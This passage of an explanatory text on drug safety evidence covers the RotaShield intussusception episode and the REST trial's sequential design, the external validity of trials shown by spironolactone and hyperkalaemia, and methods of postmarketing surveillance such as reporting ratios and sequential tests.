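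The CDC had also begun a much larger study in 19 states. In *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) compared 429 infants who had had an intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants matched by age and birth hospital. Of the infants with intussusception, 17.2% had received RotaShield, compared with 12.8% of the others. But in days 3 to 14 after the first dose, the odds of intussusception were 21.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). Most of the harm fell within those days, so the overall comparison made the increase look smaller by including months of ordinary risk.

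Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, and the committee withdrew its recommendation the same month. By December there were 99 reports. Of the 60 infants who fell ill within a week of a dose, 32 had surgery and one died.

### How many cases did RotaShield cause?

The CDC first estimated 1 case of intussusception per 2,500 to 5,000 vaccinated infants. Murphy and colleagues lowered this to 1 per 4,670 to 9,474. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) compared total hospital admissions for intussusception before and during the months when doctors used RotaShield, and found hardly any increase. They estimated 1 extra case per 66,000 to 302,000 infants using data from ten states, and later 1 per 13,500 to 31,500 using data from twenty states.

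The NIH researchers suggested that RotaShield mostly triggered intussusceptions that would have happened anyway a few weeks later. Cases would then rise after the first dose and later fall below the usual rate, so the yearly total would barely change. If they were right, the vaccine did much less harm than it seemed to.

However, only about 13% of infants had received RotaShield. If it caused 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, it would add 1.3 cases per 100,000 infants to a background of about 50, an increase of less than 3%. The rate varies from year to year, so hospital totals would hardly reveal such a small increase. Murphy and colleagues found a lower risk among vaccinated infants after three weeks, but noted that these infants tended to come from better-off families, whose risk was already lower.

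An expert panel at a workshop in September 2001 concluded that RotaShield did cause intussusception. The panel agreed on an estimate of about 1 case per 10,000 infants, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000, and called the trigger idea intriguing but unproven. The dispute continued, and Simonsen, Viboud and colleagues later reanalysed the CDC's data by age at vaccination in *More on RotaShield and Intussusception*. Age probably matters even if the vaccine multiplies the risk equally in all infants, because the background rate rises after the first few months and the same multiple then produces more cases among older infants.

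### How the REST trial worked

When Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, Merck was already testing RotaTeq, a vaccine based on a cow rotavirus, in phase II trials. Laboratory findings gave some reason to hope that it was safer. But nobody knew how RotaShield caused intussusception, so Merck could not show from the mechanism that RotaTeq would not do the same, and had to count cases instead.

Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, describe the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST). Unusually, the trial's main question was about a harm. Before it began, the researchers fixed a strict definition of intussusception and decided to count cases within 42 days of any of the three doses. They also monitored the first 7 days separately, because RotaShield had done most of its harm in that period. Infants got their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks of age, when intussusception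 is less common and extra cases are easier to detect.

RotaTeq had to pass two tests, one during the trial and one at the end.

The first was a stopping boundary. One committee, which did not know who had received the vaccine, decided whether each suspected case was real. A separate safety board then learned which arm the infant was in and compared the running totals. As with the heart attacks in VIGOR, each case is equally likely to be in either arm if the vaccine is harmless. The board could recommend stopping once the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was entirely above 1. This happens when a harmless vaccine would produce a split that lopsided less than 2.5% of the time. Five cases on the vaccine and none on placebo would not be enough (a 1 in 32 chance, or 3.1%), but six to none would (1 in 64, or 1.6%).

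The boundary for the first week was stricter. The board compared vaccine cases within 7 days of a dose with placebo cases over the full 42 days, to have more cases to work with. Because doses were often about a month apart, the planners counted 30 days after each of the first two placebo doses and 42 after the third, or 102 in all. If the vaccine were harmless, cases would be counted over 21 days in the vaccine group and 102 in the placebo group, so each case would have a 21/123 (17%) chance of being a vaccine case. The chance of three vaccine cases in a row would be only 0.5%. Three first-week vaccine cases would therefore have crossed the boundary if there had been at most one placebo case.

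The board checked the totals after every case, which makes false alarms more likely. Merck chose not to correct for this because its priority was to protect the infants. In its simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of crossing a boundary, while one that raised the risk sixfold or more almost always crossed one.

The second test came once 60,000 infants had completed follow-up. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk within 42 days had to be 10 or lower. With a harmless vaccine, the researchers expected about

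60,000 × 102/365 × 50/100,000 = 8.4 cases

If there were eight cases, no more than four could be in the vaccine group. If the result fell short, Merck would enrol another 10,000 infants and test again, up to a maximum of 100,000. This is a *group sequential* design. The result fell short at 60,000, so the trial grew to about 70,000. A trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000. But Merck could not know in advance how long the trial would take or what it would cost.

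### Would REST have caught RotaShield?

An upper limit of 10 is very loose. Without a vaccine, about 14 in 100,000 infants would have an intussusception during the 102 days. A tenfold risk would add about 126 cases per 100,000, or 1 in 800 infants, which is more than ten times the harm that RotaShield did. Merck chose 10 because it expected too few cases for the trial to meet a much lower limit. The stopping boundaries therefore had to provide most of the protection against another vaccine as harmful as RotaShield.

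Heyse and colleagues simulated trials of a vaccine with the pattern of risk that the CDC had found for RotaShield. In 85% or 91% of the simulated trials, depending on which CDC analysis the researchers used, the results crossed a stopping boundary. They conclude that RotaShield's trials would probably have stopped early if Wyeth had designed them this way.

This is probably too optimistic. If a vaccine makes intussusception 21.7 times as likely on days 3 to 14 after the first dose, and the background rate is 50 per 100,000 a year, it causes about 34 extra cases per 100,000 infants, or 1 in 2,900. That is more than three times the panel's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for RotaShield. At the panel's rate, the 35,000 vaccinated infants would have had only three or four extra cases, and the board could easily have missed the pattern.

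With so few cases, losing track of even 1% of the infants could have meant missing enough cases to change the result. Staff at more than 500 sites in 11 countries contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed safety follow-up for over 99.9% of the infants.

### What the two large trials ruled out

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reports the results of REST. Within 42 days of a dose, 6 infants on RotaTeq and 5 on placebo had intussusception. Over a full year the counts were 12 and 15. The vaccine also cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the common types of rotavirus by 94.5%.

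GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix, its vaccine derived from a human strain, in Finland and 11 Latin American countries. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (Ruiz-Palacios et al., 2006) describes the trial. A report for the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors products after approval, compares the trial's intussusception result with that of REST.

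| | RotaTeq (REST) | Rotarix |
|---|---|---|
| Infants on vaccine | 34,035 | 31,673 |
| Infants on placebo | 34,003 | 31,552 |
| Number of doses | 3 | 2 |
| Days counted after each dose | 42 | 31 |
| Relative risk of intussusception | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.4 to 6.4 | 0.30 to 2.42 |

The published relative risk of 1.6 is higher than the 1.2 expected from six cases against five because the statisticians adjusted it for the trial's sequential design. Without the adjustment, the confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 5.0.

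Both trials gave good evidence against a large increase in risk. REST ruled out a relative risk above 6.4, but not a doubling or even a fivefold increase. The RotaTeq group had one more case than the placebo group, and chance could shift that difference by about 6.5 cases either way. The data are therefore consistent with up to about 7.5 extra cases among 34,035 infants, or 22 per 100,000. RotaShield caused about 10 extra cases per 100,000. So a trial of nearly 70,000 infants, designed around this one harm, did not rule out a total excess as large as RotaShield's.

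The timing is more reassuring, because most of RotaShield's extra cases came in the first week or so after a dose, and REST ran to the end without crossing its safety boundary for that first week.

### The smaller risk that surveillance found

Regulators asked for more studies after they approved the vaccines, and some of these found a risk of intussusception. Utah Public Radio (2012) reports that studies in Australia and Mexico found about a fivefold increase in the first week after vaccination. A US study of 786,725 doses of RotaTeq found no increase, but only 309,844 of those were first doses. One extra case per 100,000 first doses would have added only about three cases.

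Later American data showed an increase in intussusception. According to *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination*, researchers found a small risk in the first week after the first dose of RotaTeq in Australia and the United States. They also found a small risk after the first dose of Rotarix in Mexico and after the second in Brazil. Estimates vary by country, but most range from about one to a few extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants.

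No feasible trial could have detected this. Suppose a vaccine multiplies the risk by five in the week after the first dose. The background rate for one week is about 1 per 100,000, so the vaccine adds about 4 cases per 100,000. By the formula for comparing two arms, a trial with 80% power would need about 300,000 infants per arm if the researchers counted only cases in that week, and about 1.7 million per arm if they counted all cases over REST's 102 days. Naming the right window in advance therefore makes the trial less than a fifth as large.

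Pooling the trials doesn't solve the problem either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials of five vaccines, with 200,594 infants. Within 31 days of vaccination, there were 11 cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and 9 in the placebo group. A vaccine that causes 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants would have added about two cases to the vaccine group's total.

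Both vaccines stayed in use because they prevent far more illness than they cause. In its 1999 recommendations, the CDC estimated that, without vaccination, 1 in 78 American children (about 1,280 per 100,000) would be hospitalized with rotavirus before the age of five. If a vaccine prevents most of those admissions, it keeps roughly a thousand children out of hospital for every few who have an intussusception.

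The balance of benefit and risk is even more favourable in poorer countries. MDedge reports that a study in Africa found no increase in intussusception after Rotarix, and cites an estimate that vaccination prevented 21,000 rotavirus deaths in 29 African countries in 2016.

### What the delay cost

In the United States, the CDC had expected RotaShield to prevent at least two thirds of hospital admissions for rotavirus, or about 850 per 100,000 children, compared with 10 cases of intussusception. But rotavirus killed only about 1 American child in 200,000. One of the 60 infants whose intussusception began within a week of RotaShield died, so the vaccine could have caused about half as many American deaths as it prevented. Parents and doctors were also unlikely to accept emergency surgery on healthy babies to prevent a disease that American hospitals could usually treat.

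In poor countries the comparison was very different. Peter and Myers put deaths from rotavirus at 452,000 a year. With about 130 million births a year, that is roughly 350 deaths per 100,000 children worldwide, and more in the poorest countries. If RotaShield had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 175 children per 100,000. Even if all 10 infants with intussusception had died, the vaccine would have saved more than 17 children for each one it killed.

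The CDC's advisory committee recognised this in *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, which said that the decision might not apply where the disease was a greater burden. But only the United States had licensed RotaShield, and soon no country was using it. Another government would have found it hard to give its infants a vaccine that Americans had rejected as too dangerous.

There were also better reasons for caution. Peter and Myers report that in some developing countries up to 54% of children with intussusception died, compared with 0.3% in rich countries. Nobody had good figures for how common intussusception already was in most poor countries, or knew whether RotaShield would cause more cases there. A scandal could also have damaged trust in other vaccines that save even more lives. These were reasons to introduce the vaccine gradually and monitor it closely, but they don't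 obviously justify leaving it unused while hundreds of thousands of children died of rotavirus each year.

The FDA licensed RotaTeq in February 2006, more than six years after Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. REST took four of those years. Rotavirus killed about 452,000 children a year, or almost 3 million between the withdrawal and the new license. RotaShield could have saved only some of them, because poor countries would have had to fund and deliver it, and nobody knew how well it would work there. If it had reached one child in ten and halved those children's risk of dying from rotavirus, it would have prevented about 140,000 deaths.

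A World Health Organization meeting in February 2000 concluded that it would be unethical not to run further studies of rotavirus vaccines. That was surely right, since the studies led to two vaccines with a much lower risk than RotaShield's. It is less clear that children in the poorest countries should have had to wait for them. A trial like REST protects infants from a vaccine that might harm 1 in several thousand. Where rotavirus kills 1 child in 300, delaying vaccination several years for such a trial is likely to cause more deaths than the trial prevents.

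## Judging whether trial results apply to the patients who will take the drug

In REST, infants got their first dose of rotavirus vaccine by 12 weeks of age, so the trial is weaker evidence about a baby who gets a first dose at seven months. *External validity* is how well a trial's result holds for people and conditions outside the trial. It can matter a lot for safety, as doctors in Ontario found with the heart drug spironolactone.

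### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

Spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium. Many people with heart failure also take ACE inhibitors, which have the same effect. Too much potassium in the blood (*hyperkalaemia*) can stop the heart.

In 1999 the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) showed that adding a low dose of spironolactone to standard treatment cut the risk of death by 30% in people with severe heart failure. CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a French teaching text, puts the benefit at one death prevented for every nine patients treated for 18 months. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo had serious hyperkalaemia, not a significant difference. With a little over 800 patients in each arm, the data were consistent with anything from no extra cases to about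 17 extra per 1,000 patients.

The researchers excluded people with poor kidney function (blood creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL) or high blood potassium (above 5.0 mmol/L). They tested participants' potassium every four weeks for the first 12 weeks and every few months after that.

*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people in Ontario aged 66 or over. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital with heart failure, 34 per 1,000 took spironolactone in 1994. The figure jumped after RALES and reached 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Over the same years, hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000 patients, and deaths from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. The researchers estimated 560 extra admissions (95% confidence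 interval 285 to 754) and 73 extra deaths (27 to 120) in 2001 alone.

The study found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but this is weak evidence that spironolactone saved no lives in Ontario. The share of patients taking it had risen by about 12 percentage points. If it had prevented one death for every nine of these extra users, the overall death rate would have fallen by only about 1.3 percentage points, which a comparison over time could easily miss.

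### Who was eligible

A doctor judging whether a trial applies to a patient can start with its eligibility rules. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 studies that applied the rules of trials to groups of ordinary patients with the same disease. Half of the 305 trials would have excluded at least 77% of the patients.

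| Condition | Number of trials | Median share of patients excluded | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 17 | 96% | 64–100% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 51 | 84% | 42–100% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 51 | 84% | 56–99% |
| High blood pressure | 22 | 83% | 2–99% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 7 | 82% | 49–97% |
| Heart failure | 25 | 65% | 19–92% |
| Breast cancer | 12 | 57% | 29–81% |
| HIV infection | 32 | 42% | 0–68% |
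| Atrial fibrillation | 4 | 35% | 32–41% |

Some of these figures are probably too high, because many of the studies included patients for whom the treatment was not really intended. In the comparisons that He and colleagues judged least prone to bias, the trials excluded 60% of patients on average. But most studies applied only some of each trial's eligibility rules, which makes the estimates too low. Exclusion rates did not change significantly between the 1990s and 2018, though they seem to have risen for depression. *Equiflow* cites a study of 158 antidepressant trials, in which those from 2010 to 2014 would have excluded 91% of ordinary outpatients and earlier ones 84%.

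Drug trials often leave out old people. Rothwell (2005), in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*, cites a review of 214 drug trials in heart attack patients, more than 60% of which excluded people over 75. According to *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, more than half of heart attacks occur in that age group. *Rationale, Strengths, and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology* describes a study of about 125,000 cancer patients in Alberta. Exclusion rules common to most cancer trials would have kept out 38% of them, and nearly two thirds of those excluded were over 75.

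A high exclusion rate does not show that the drug would have affected the excluded patients differently. Some exclusions are plainly right, such as keeping out people allergic to the drug.

### Who joined

Most eligible patients never enter a trial. Their doctor may not refer them to a hospital, or may refer them to a hospital or specialist not taking part. Others are never invited, or decline. Rothwell gives a plausible range for the losses at each of these steps and from the eligibility rules. Because these losses compound, a hospital trial might enrol anywhere from 42% of the patients in its area to fewer than 1 in 10,000.

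Patients who join trials tend to be healthier than those who don't. Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*. Serious adverse events are mostly deaths and emergency hospital admissions, and trials must report them whatever their cause. The researchers counted these events in 483 drug trials with 636,267 participants, and compared the totals with those expected for Welsh patients of the same age and sex with the same disease.

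Trial participants had fewer events than expected in 18 of 21 diseases, although for six of these the confidence interval included no difference. The median ratio of observed to expected events was 0.60. The ratio was 0.46 for type 2 diabetes and 0.27 for dementia. Participants also had fewer other illnesses, but this explained only part of the gap. Better care during trials and incomplete reporting may explain some of the rest, so the ratios do not measure selection alone.

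Some trials also remove vulnerable people after they have joined. In two trials of carvedilol, a drug for heart failure, everyone took the drug for a period before random assignment. In one trial 6% of patients, and in the other 9%, were not randomized because their heart failure worsened or they had other adverse events, some of them fatal. Complications were much less common among those who remained, so the randomized part of these trials alone understates the risk of starting the drug.

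### How doctors monitored them

RALES in effect tested spironolactone together with regular blood tests. In Tayside, a region of Scotland with about 400,000 people, doctors seem to have provided both. Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, studied the same kind of patients as the Ontario researchers. Between early 1999 and late 2001, the share taking spironolactone rose from 20% to 70%, far higher than in Ontario. Yet outpatient tests showing serious hyperkalaemia fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients, and to 2.9 by 2007.

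Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia did not rise in Tayside either. Ontario had about 30 times as many people, so an increase proportionate to Ontario's would have meant about 19 extra admissions a year in Tayside, or nearly five a quarter. Tayside had two admissions in total in the last quarter of 2001.

Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring for the lack of a rise in serious hyperkalaemia. Their figures work out at about five potassium tests per spironolactone patient every six months, both before and after RALES, so testing kept up with the rapid growth in prescriptions. Mild hyperkalaemia did become more common, as one would expect if doctors were catching the problem before it became serious. Of the 578 patients who developed serious hyperkalaemia while taking the drug between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking it.

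This explanation is plausible but unproven. Wei and colleagues started out believing that their region managed the risk better than Canada did, and they did not adjust for other differences between patients. Still, differences in dose are unlikely to explain the result, because about a quarter of Tayside's heart failure patients on spironolactone took more than 50 mg a day, over twice the target dose in RALES.

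### Other drugs, length of treatment and everyday use

Participants may also differ from ordinary patients in the other drugs they take. Only about one in ten RALES participants took a beta blocker, but these drugs, which can raise potassium slightly, soon became standard treatment for heart failure. Rothwell notes that drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure work less well in elderly patients who cannot stop taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, so a trial that bans these painkillers may overstate the benefit.

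Many trials are also much shorter than ordinary treatment. People with hard-to-treat epilepsy need drugs for years, but most trials of new epilepsy drugs follow patients for only a few weeks. Fewer than half of schizophrenia trials last longer than six weeks, and only a fifth last longer than six months. Enrolling more people in a six-week trial will not reveal a harm that takes a year to develop.

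Finally, doctors may not use the drug as the researchers did. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which spironolactone prescriptions rose sevenfold after RALES, but 31% of the patients had creatinine or potassium levels that would have kept them out of the trial. *Hyperkalemia in heart failure* illustrates the possible consequences with a later trial of spironolactone in another form of heart failure. Among participants in the Americas with poor kidney function, treating 100 people would prevent nine of the events that the trial was designed to reduce, but hyperkalaemia would force 27 to stop the drug.

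The results of surgery depend greatly on who operates. A trial of an operation to clear a narrowed neck artery initially rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied, and 0.14% of its patients died from the operation. In 46 sets of results published over the next five years, the death rate was 1.11%, about eight times as high.

### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose a drug harms 0.2% of younger patients and 2% of older ones. If 20% of the people in a trial are older, the average is

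0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%

If 60% of the patients who later take the drug are older, it becomes

0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.28%

The drug now harms 128 people in every 10,000 instead of 56, although it is no more dangerous to any individual.

Researchers can correct for this by *reweighting* the trial, which means giving each participant a weight equal to their age group's share of patients in practice divided by its share in the trial. Here an older participant counts as 60/20, or 3 people, and a younger one as 40/80, or half a person. If 5,000 people took the drug in the trial, it would typically harm 8 of the 4,000 younger participants and 20 of the 1,000 older ones. After reweighting, these 28 cases count as 8 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 64, and 64 in 5,000 is 1.28%.

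The corrected figure is less precise because it depends heavily on the 20 older cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.8%. If 60% of the participants had been older, the interval would have been about 1.0% to 1.6%. Similarly, if nobody in the trial suffered a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate among older people is based on only the 1,000 older participants.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, participants have the same risk as the patients they represent. A European trial of the neck artery operation shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. In that trial, 62 patients assigned to surgery did not have it because surgeons or anaesthetists judged them too frail. They were similar to the patients assigned to drug treatment alone in age, blood pressure, previous strokes and other recorded characteristics, but within five years 52% of them had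 a stroke or died, compared with 27% of the patients assigned to drug treatment alone. Reweighting by the recorded characteristics could not have corrected for this difference, because the data did not include the frailty the doctors had noticed.

If a trial has no older participants, there is nobody to reweight, and the formula for the weight divides by zero. Researchers then have to make an assumption about the rate of harm in older people. If they assumed it was the same as in younger people, they would predict a rate of 0.2% for the drug above, when the true rate in practice was 1.28%.

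### What one needs to know to carry a result over

Rothwell asks researchers to report enough about their patients, treatments and follow-up for doctors to judge which patients the results apply to, a judgement he thinks takes clinical rather than statistical expertise. He does not expect a trial to apply to everyone.

Even experts may not know which differences between patients matter. Rothwell compares two trials in which people who had already had a stroke or a warning stroke took warfarin, which prevents clots. In one trial the patients had an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, and in the other they had a normal rhythm. Patients with a normal rhythm had 27 brain haemorrhages in 735 patient-years, while those with atrial fibrillation had no proven ones in 507. After adjustment for age, warfarin intensity and other factors, the risk of haemorrhage was 19 times as high in patients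 with a normal rhythm, although the confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 250. Doctors might have expected heart rhythm to affect the risk of another clot, but not the safety of warfarin.

The patients with a normal rhythm were at especially high risk if brain scans showed a kind of damage called leucoaraiosis. Leucoaraiosis cannot explain the difference between the trials, because it was twice as common in the trial with no proven haemorrhages.

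Cartwright, the philosopher who worked with Deaton on randomization, argues that a trial shows only that a treatment worked somewhere. To conclude that it will work elsewhere, we need to know that it can play the same causal role there, and that the other conditions it depends on, called *support factors*, are present. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Hardie discuss a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave advice to mothers. A similar programme in Bangladesh had disappointing results, partly because men often did the shopping there and mothers-in-law had a large say in who ate what. Equally good advice could have little effect there because the mothers who received it did not control the food.

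The safe use of spironolactone depended on support factors that included working kidneys and regular blood tests. Doctors knew that the kidneys remove potassium, so they could have predicted which patients were in danger. Nobody had comparable knowledge about warfarin and brain haemorrhage. Cartwright's account explains what went wrong in both cases, but it would have helped doctors in advance only with spironolactone.

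### Evidence that trial results often hold

Patients can also die when doctors doubt trial results too much. Rothwell reports that complications of warfarin were much less common in trials of people with atrial fibrillation than in ordinary practice. Partly because of this difference, doctors gave warfarin to too few patients over 75, who make up more than 70% of people with the condition and have the most to gain from treatment.

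Taking part in a trial does not in itself seem to change patients' outcomes much. In a Cochrane review of more than 80 studies, Vist and colleagues (2008) found that trial participants fared about as well as similar patients who received similar treatment outside the trials. This is reassuring about applying trial results to patients who resemble the participants, but the comparison does not cover patients whom trials exclude.

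Researchers can also check trials against medical or insurance records. In a *target trial emulation*, they choose patients from these records who meet a trial's eligibility rules, and compare those who took the drug with similar patients who did not or who took an alternative. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 trials using three American insurance databases. The correlation between the results of the emulations and the trials was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. But the project chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and eligibility rules could be measured in insurance claims, as Heyard and colleagues explain in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*.

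*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to 106 pairs of trials and emulations, and found a weaker correlation of 0.58. In 79% of pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance could plausibly explain, compared with about 95% expected if chance were the only source of disagreement. Among the 62 emulations that followed the trial's design most closely, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% of pairs agreed. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in design rather than from trial results failing to apply to ordinary care.

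Emulations can mislead too, because doctors choose who gets a treatment. In the European trial of neck surgery, Rothwell compared the patients who had the operation with the 62 who were assigned to it but did not have it. Surgery seemed to halve the odds of a stroke or death, and adjusting for the patients' recorded characteristics made the apparent benefit even larger, but the randomized comparison showed no overall benefit. Rothwell admits that the example is contrived, since the 62 missed surgery because they were frail, but a milder version of the same bias could affect any emulation.

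The emulations also copy the trials' eligibility rules, so they cannot show that a result holds for excluded patients. But once an emulation has matched a trial, researchers can extend it to groups the trial left out, such as pregnant women or people with several diseases.

Wang and colleagues compared only relative effects, such as the ratio of two death rates. Even if a drug's relative risk is the same in practice as in the trial, the drug will harm more people if the background rate is higher in practice. Researchers can correct for this by applying the trial's relative risk to the background rate in practice, but this doesn't work for a harm that never occurs without the drug.

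## Looking for rare harms after approval

A harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people will probably not appear in a drug's trials, but if a million people take the drug after approval, it will harm about ten of them. Ten cases may be enough to reveal the harm if someone suspects the drug and can estimate how many cases would have occurred without it. But ordinary patients have no control arm, and nobody checks on them at planned times. *Postmarketing surveillance*, the search for harms after approval, therefore uses several methods, each prone to different errors.

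### Reports from doctors and patients

The simplest method is for the regulator to collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has hurt someone. Companies must also pass on the reports they receive. These *spontaneous reports* can draw attention to a harm nobody had thought of, but they can't show how common it is, because many cases go unreported and the regulator often has only a rough idea of how many people took the drug.

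Companies don't always pass reports on. According to Drugwatch's *FDA Sends Warning Letter to Ozempic Maker Over Potential Unreported Side Effects* (2026), the FDA accused Novo Nordisk of failing to report the deaths of three patients taking its diabetes and weight loss drugs. The agency did not say the drugs caused the deaths.

Statisticians partly get around the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose a regulator's database contains these (invented) numbers:

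| | Sudden vision loss | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 3,998,000 | 4,000,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of the drug's reports that mention vision loss, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

(40 / 20,000) / (2,000 / 4,000,000) = 0.2% / 0.05% = 4

A common rule of thumb, which this drug would easily meet, is to look more closely if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-square test suggests that the difference is not just luck.

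However, the ratio does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of vision loss. If a news story led three times as many users with vision loss to report it, the ratio would rise to about 12, though the drug would be no more dangerous. If the drug also caused nausea and patients sent in another 20,000 reports about that, the ratio would fall to 2. A diabetes drug could also have a high ratio even if it is harmless, because diabetes itself damages the eyes. Murray, Schifano and colleagues, in *Potential Eye Disorders in People With and Without Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, therefore examined reports about people with and without the disease.

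Even a detailed report can name the wrong drug as the cause. Hammad and colleagues point out that a toxic drug taken for a long time can cause an illness that appears only after the patient has switched to another drug.

### Why doctors noticed the vaccine clots so quickly

Spontaneous reports work best for an illness that hardly ever occurs without the drug or vaccine. In 2021 they helped reveal a rare and often fatal reaction to the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines, in which people developed blood clots together with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Both vaccines use a modified adenovirus, a kind of virus that often causes colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body's cells.

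AstraZeneca's American trial gave the vaccine to 21,583 people. In March 2021 its independent safety board searched specifically for clots in the veins that drain the brain, and found none. By the rule of three, this put the upper limit on the risk at about 1 in 7,200. Later estimates of the risk of clots with low platelets were around 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000, depending on age. Even at 1 in 50,000, a trial of this size had a 65% chance of having no cases.

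In Johnson & Johnson's trial of about 44,000 people, one young man who had received the vaccine developed a clot in these veins. The company paused the trial in October 2020 and resumed it after finding no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible.

Ordinary use soon provided much stronger evidence. In March 2021 doctors at Oslo University Hospital treated five health workers aged 32 to 54 who had blood clots and low platelet counts. All had fallen ill 7 to 10 days after a first dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and three died. By then, Norway had given the vaccine to just over 130,000 people.

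Four of the five had clots in the veins that drain the brain, which normally affect between 1 and 2 people per 100,000 a year. Taking 1.5 as the rate, the number of such cases to expect in four weeks was

130,000 × 1.5/100,000 × 28/365 = 0.15

The probability of four or more cases would then be about 1 in 50,000. The low platelet counts make coincidence even less plausible, because they usually lead to bleeding rather than clots.

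Suppose the vaccine had instead caused five heart attacks in a group where 3 people per 1,000 normally have one each year. Doctors would have seen about 35 heart attacks in those four weeks instead of 30, and probably nobody would have suspected the vaccine.

Other features made the syndrome easy to spot. The patients had been healthy, they knew the date of their injection, and the time from injection to illness varied by only a few days between them. Doctors had seen the same combination before, as a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, so they knew which antibodies to test for. Britain had given far more doses than Norway, but mostly to older people, who are less prone to the syndrome.

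The European Union authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine on 29 January. Denmark suspended it on 11 March, and on 7 April the EMA concluded that the clots were a very rare side effect. US authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April, about six weeks after authorizing it, because of six cases in 6.8 million doses.

### Counting cases in health records

In *active surveillance*, researchers look for cases in medical or insurance records instead of waiting for reports. The FDA's Sentinel system covers drugs and other medical products, and the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC runs with several large health care organizations, covers vaccines. The records show who received a product and what happened to them afterwards, so researchers can calculate how often a harm occurs among those people and compare that rate with the rate in another group.

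Denmark and Norway have national records of this kind. Pottegård and colleagues (2021) used them to follow 281,264 people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. Within four weeks of vaccination, seven people had clots in the veins that drain the brain, compared with about 0.35 expected at the usual rate. That is about 2.4 extra cases per 100,000 people.

For a new vaccine, researchers often repeat the analysis every week. As in a trial, repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so they use a *sequential test* with a stricter threshold. A common one compares the number of cases so far, *c*, with the number expected without the vaccine, *E*. When *c* is larger than *E*, the researchers calculate

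*c* × ln(*c*/*E*) − (*c* − *E*)

They raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, which is about 3.5 if they plan to keep watching until they would expect ten cases. Suppose they expect two cases by a certain week. If they have seen six, the formula gives 2.6, so they keep watching. If they have seen seven, it gives 3.8, and they investigate. A single ordinary test would have raised the alarm at six, since a harmless vaccine would produce six or more only 1.7% of the time.

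The most common error in these comparisons comes from differences between patients. Hammad and colleagues give the example of insulin, which many people with type 2 diabetes start late in the disease, when their risk of a heart attack is already high. Insulin can then seem to cause heart attacks. A safer drug can also look dangerous. If most drugs of one type can damage the kidneys, doctors may give the one that does not to patients with weak kidneys, and kidney failure will then be more common among people who take that drug than among those who take the others.

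Researchers can adjust only for the differences that the records show, and adding more patients doesn't help with the rest.

Health records can also show that an alarm was probably false. The FDA investigated reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Finds No Increased Suicide Risk With GLP-1 Medications* describes a Sentinel comparison of self-harm among 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug and 1,081,155 who started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. In January the FDA (2026) announced that it had found no increased risk and asked companies to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from the labels that had them.

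### Comparing people with themselves

*Self-controlled designs* study only people who had the event. Researchers check whether it happened more often during a *risk period*, such as the days after a vaccination, than at other times in the same people's lives. Comparing people with themselves avoids many of the differences between patients.

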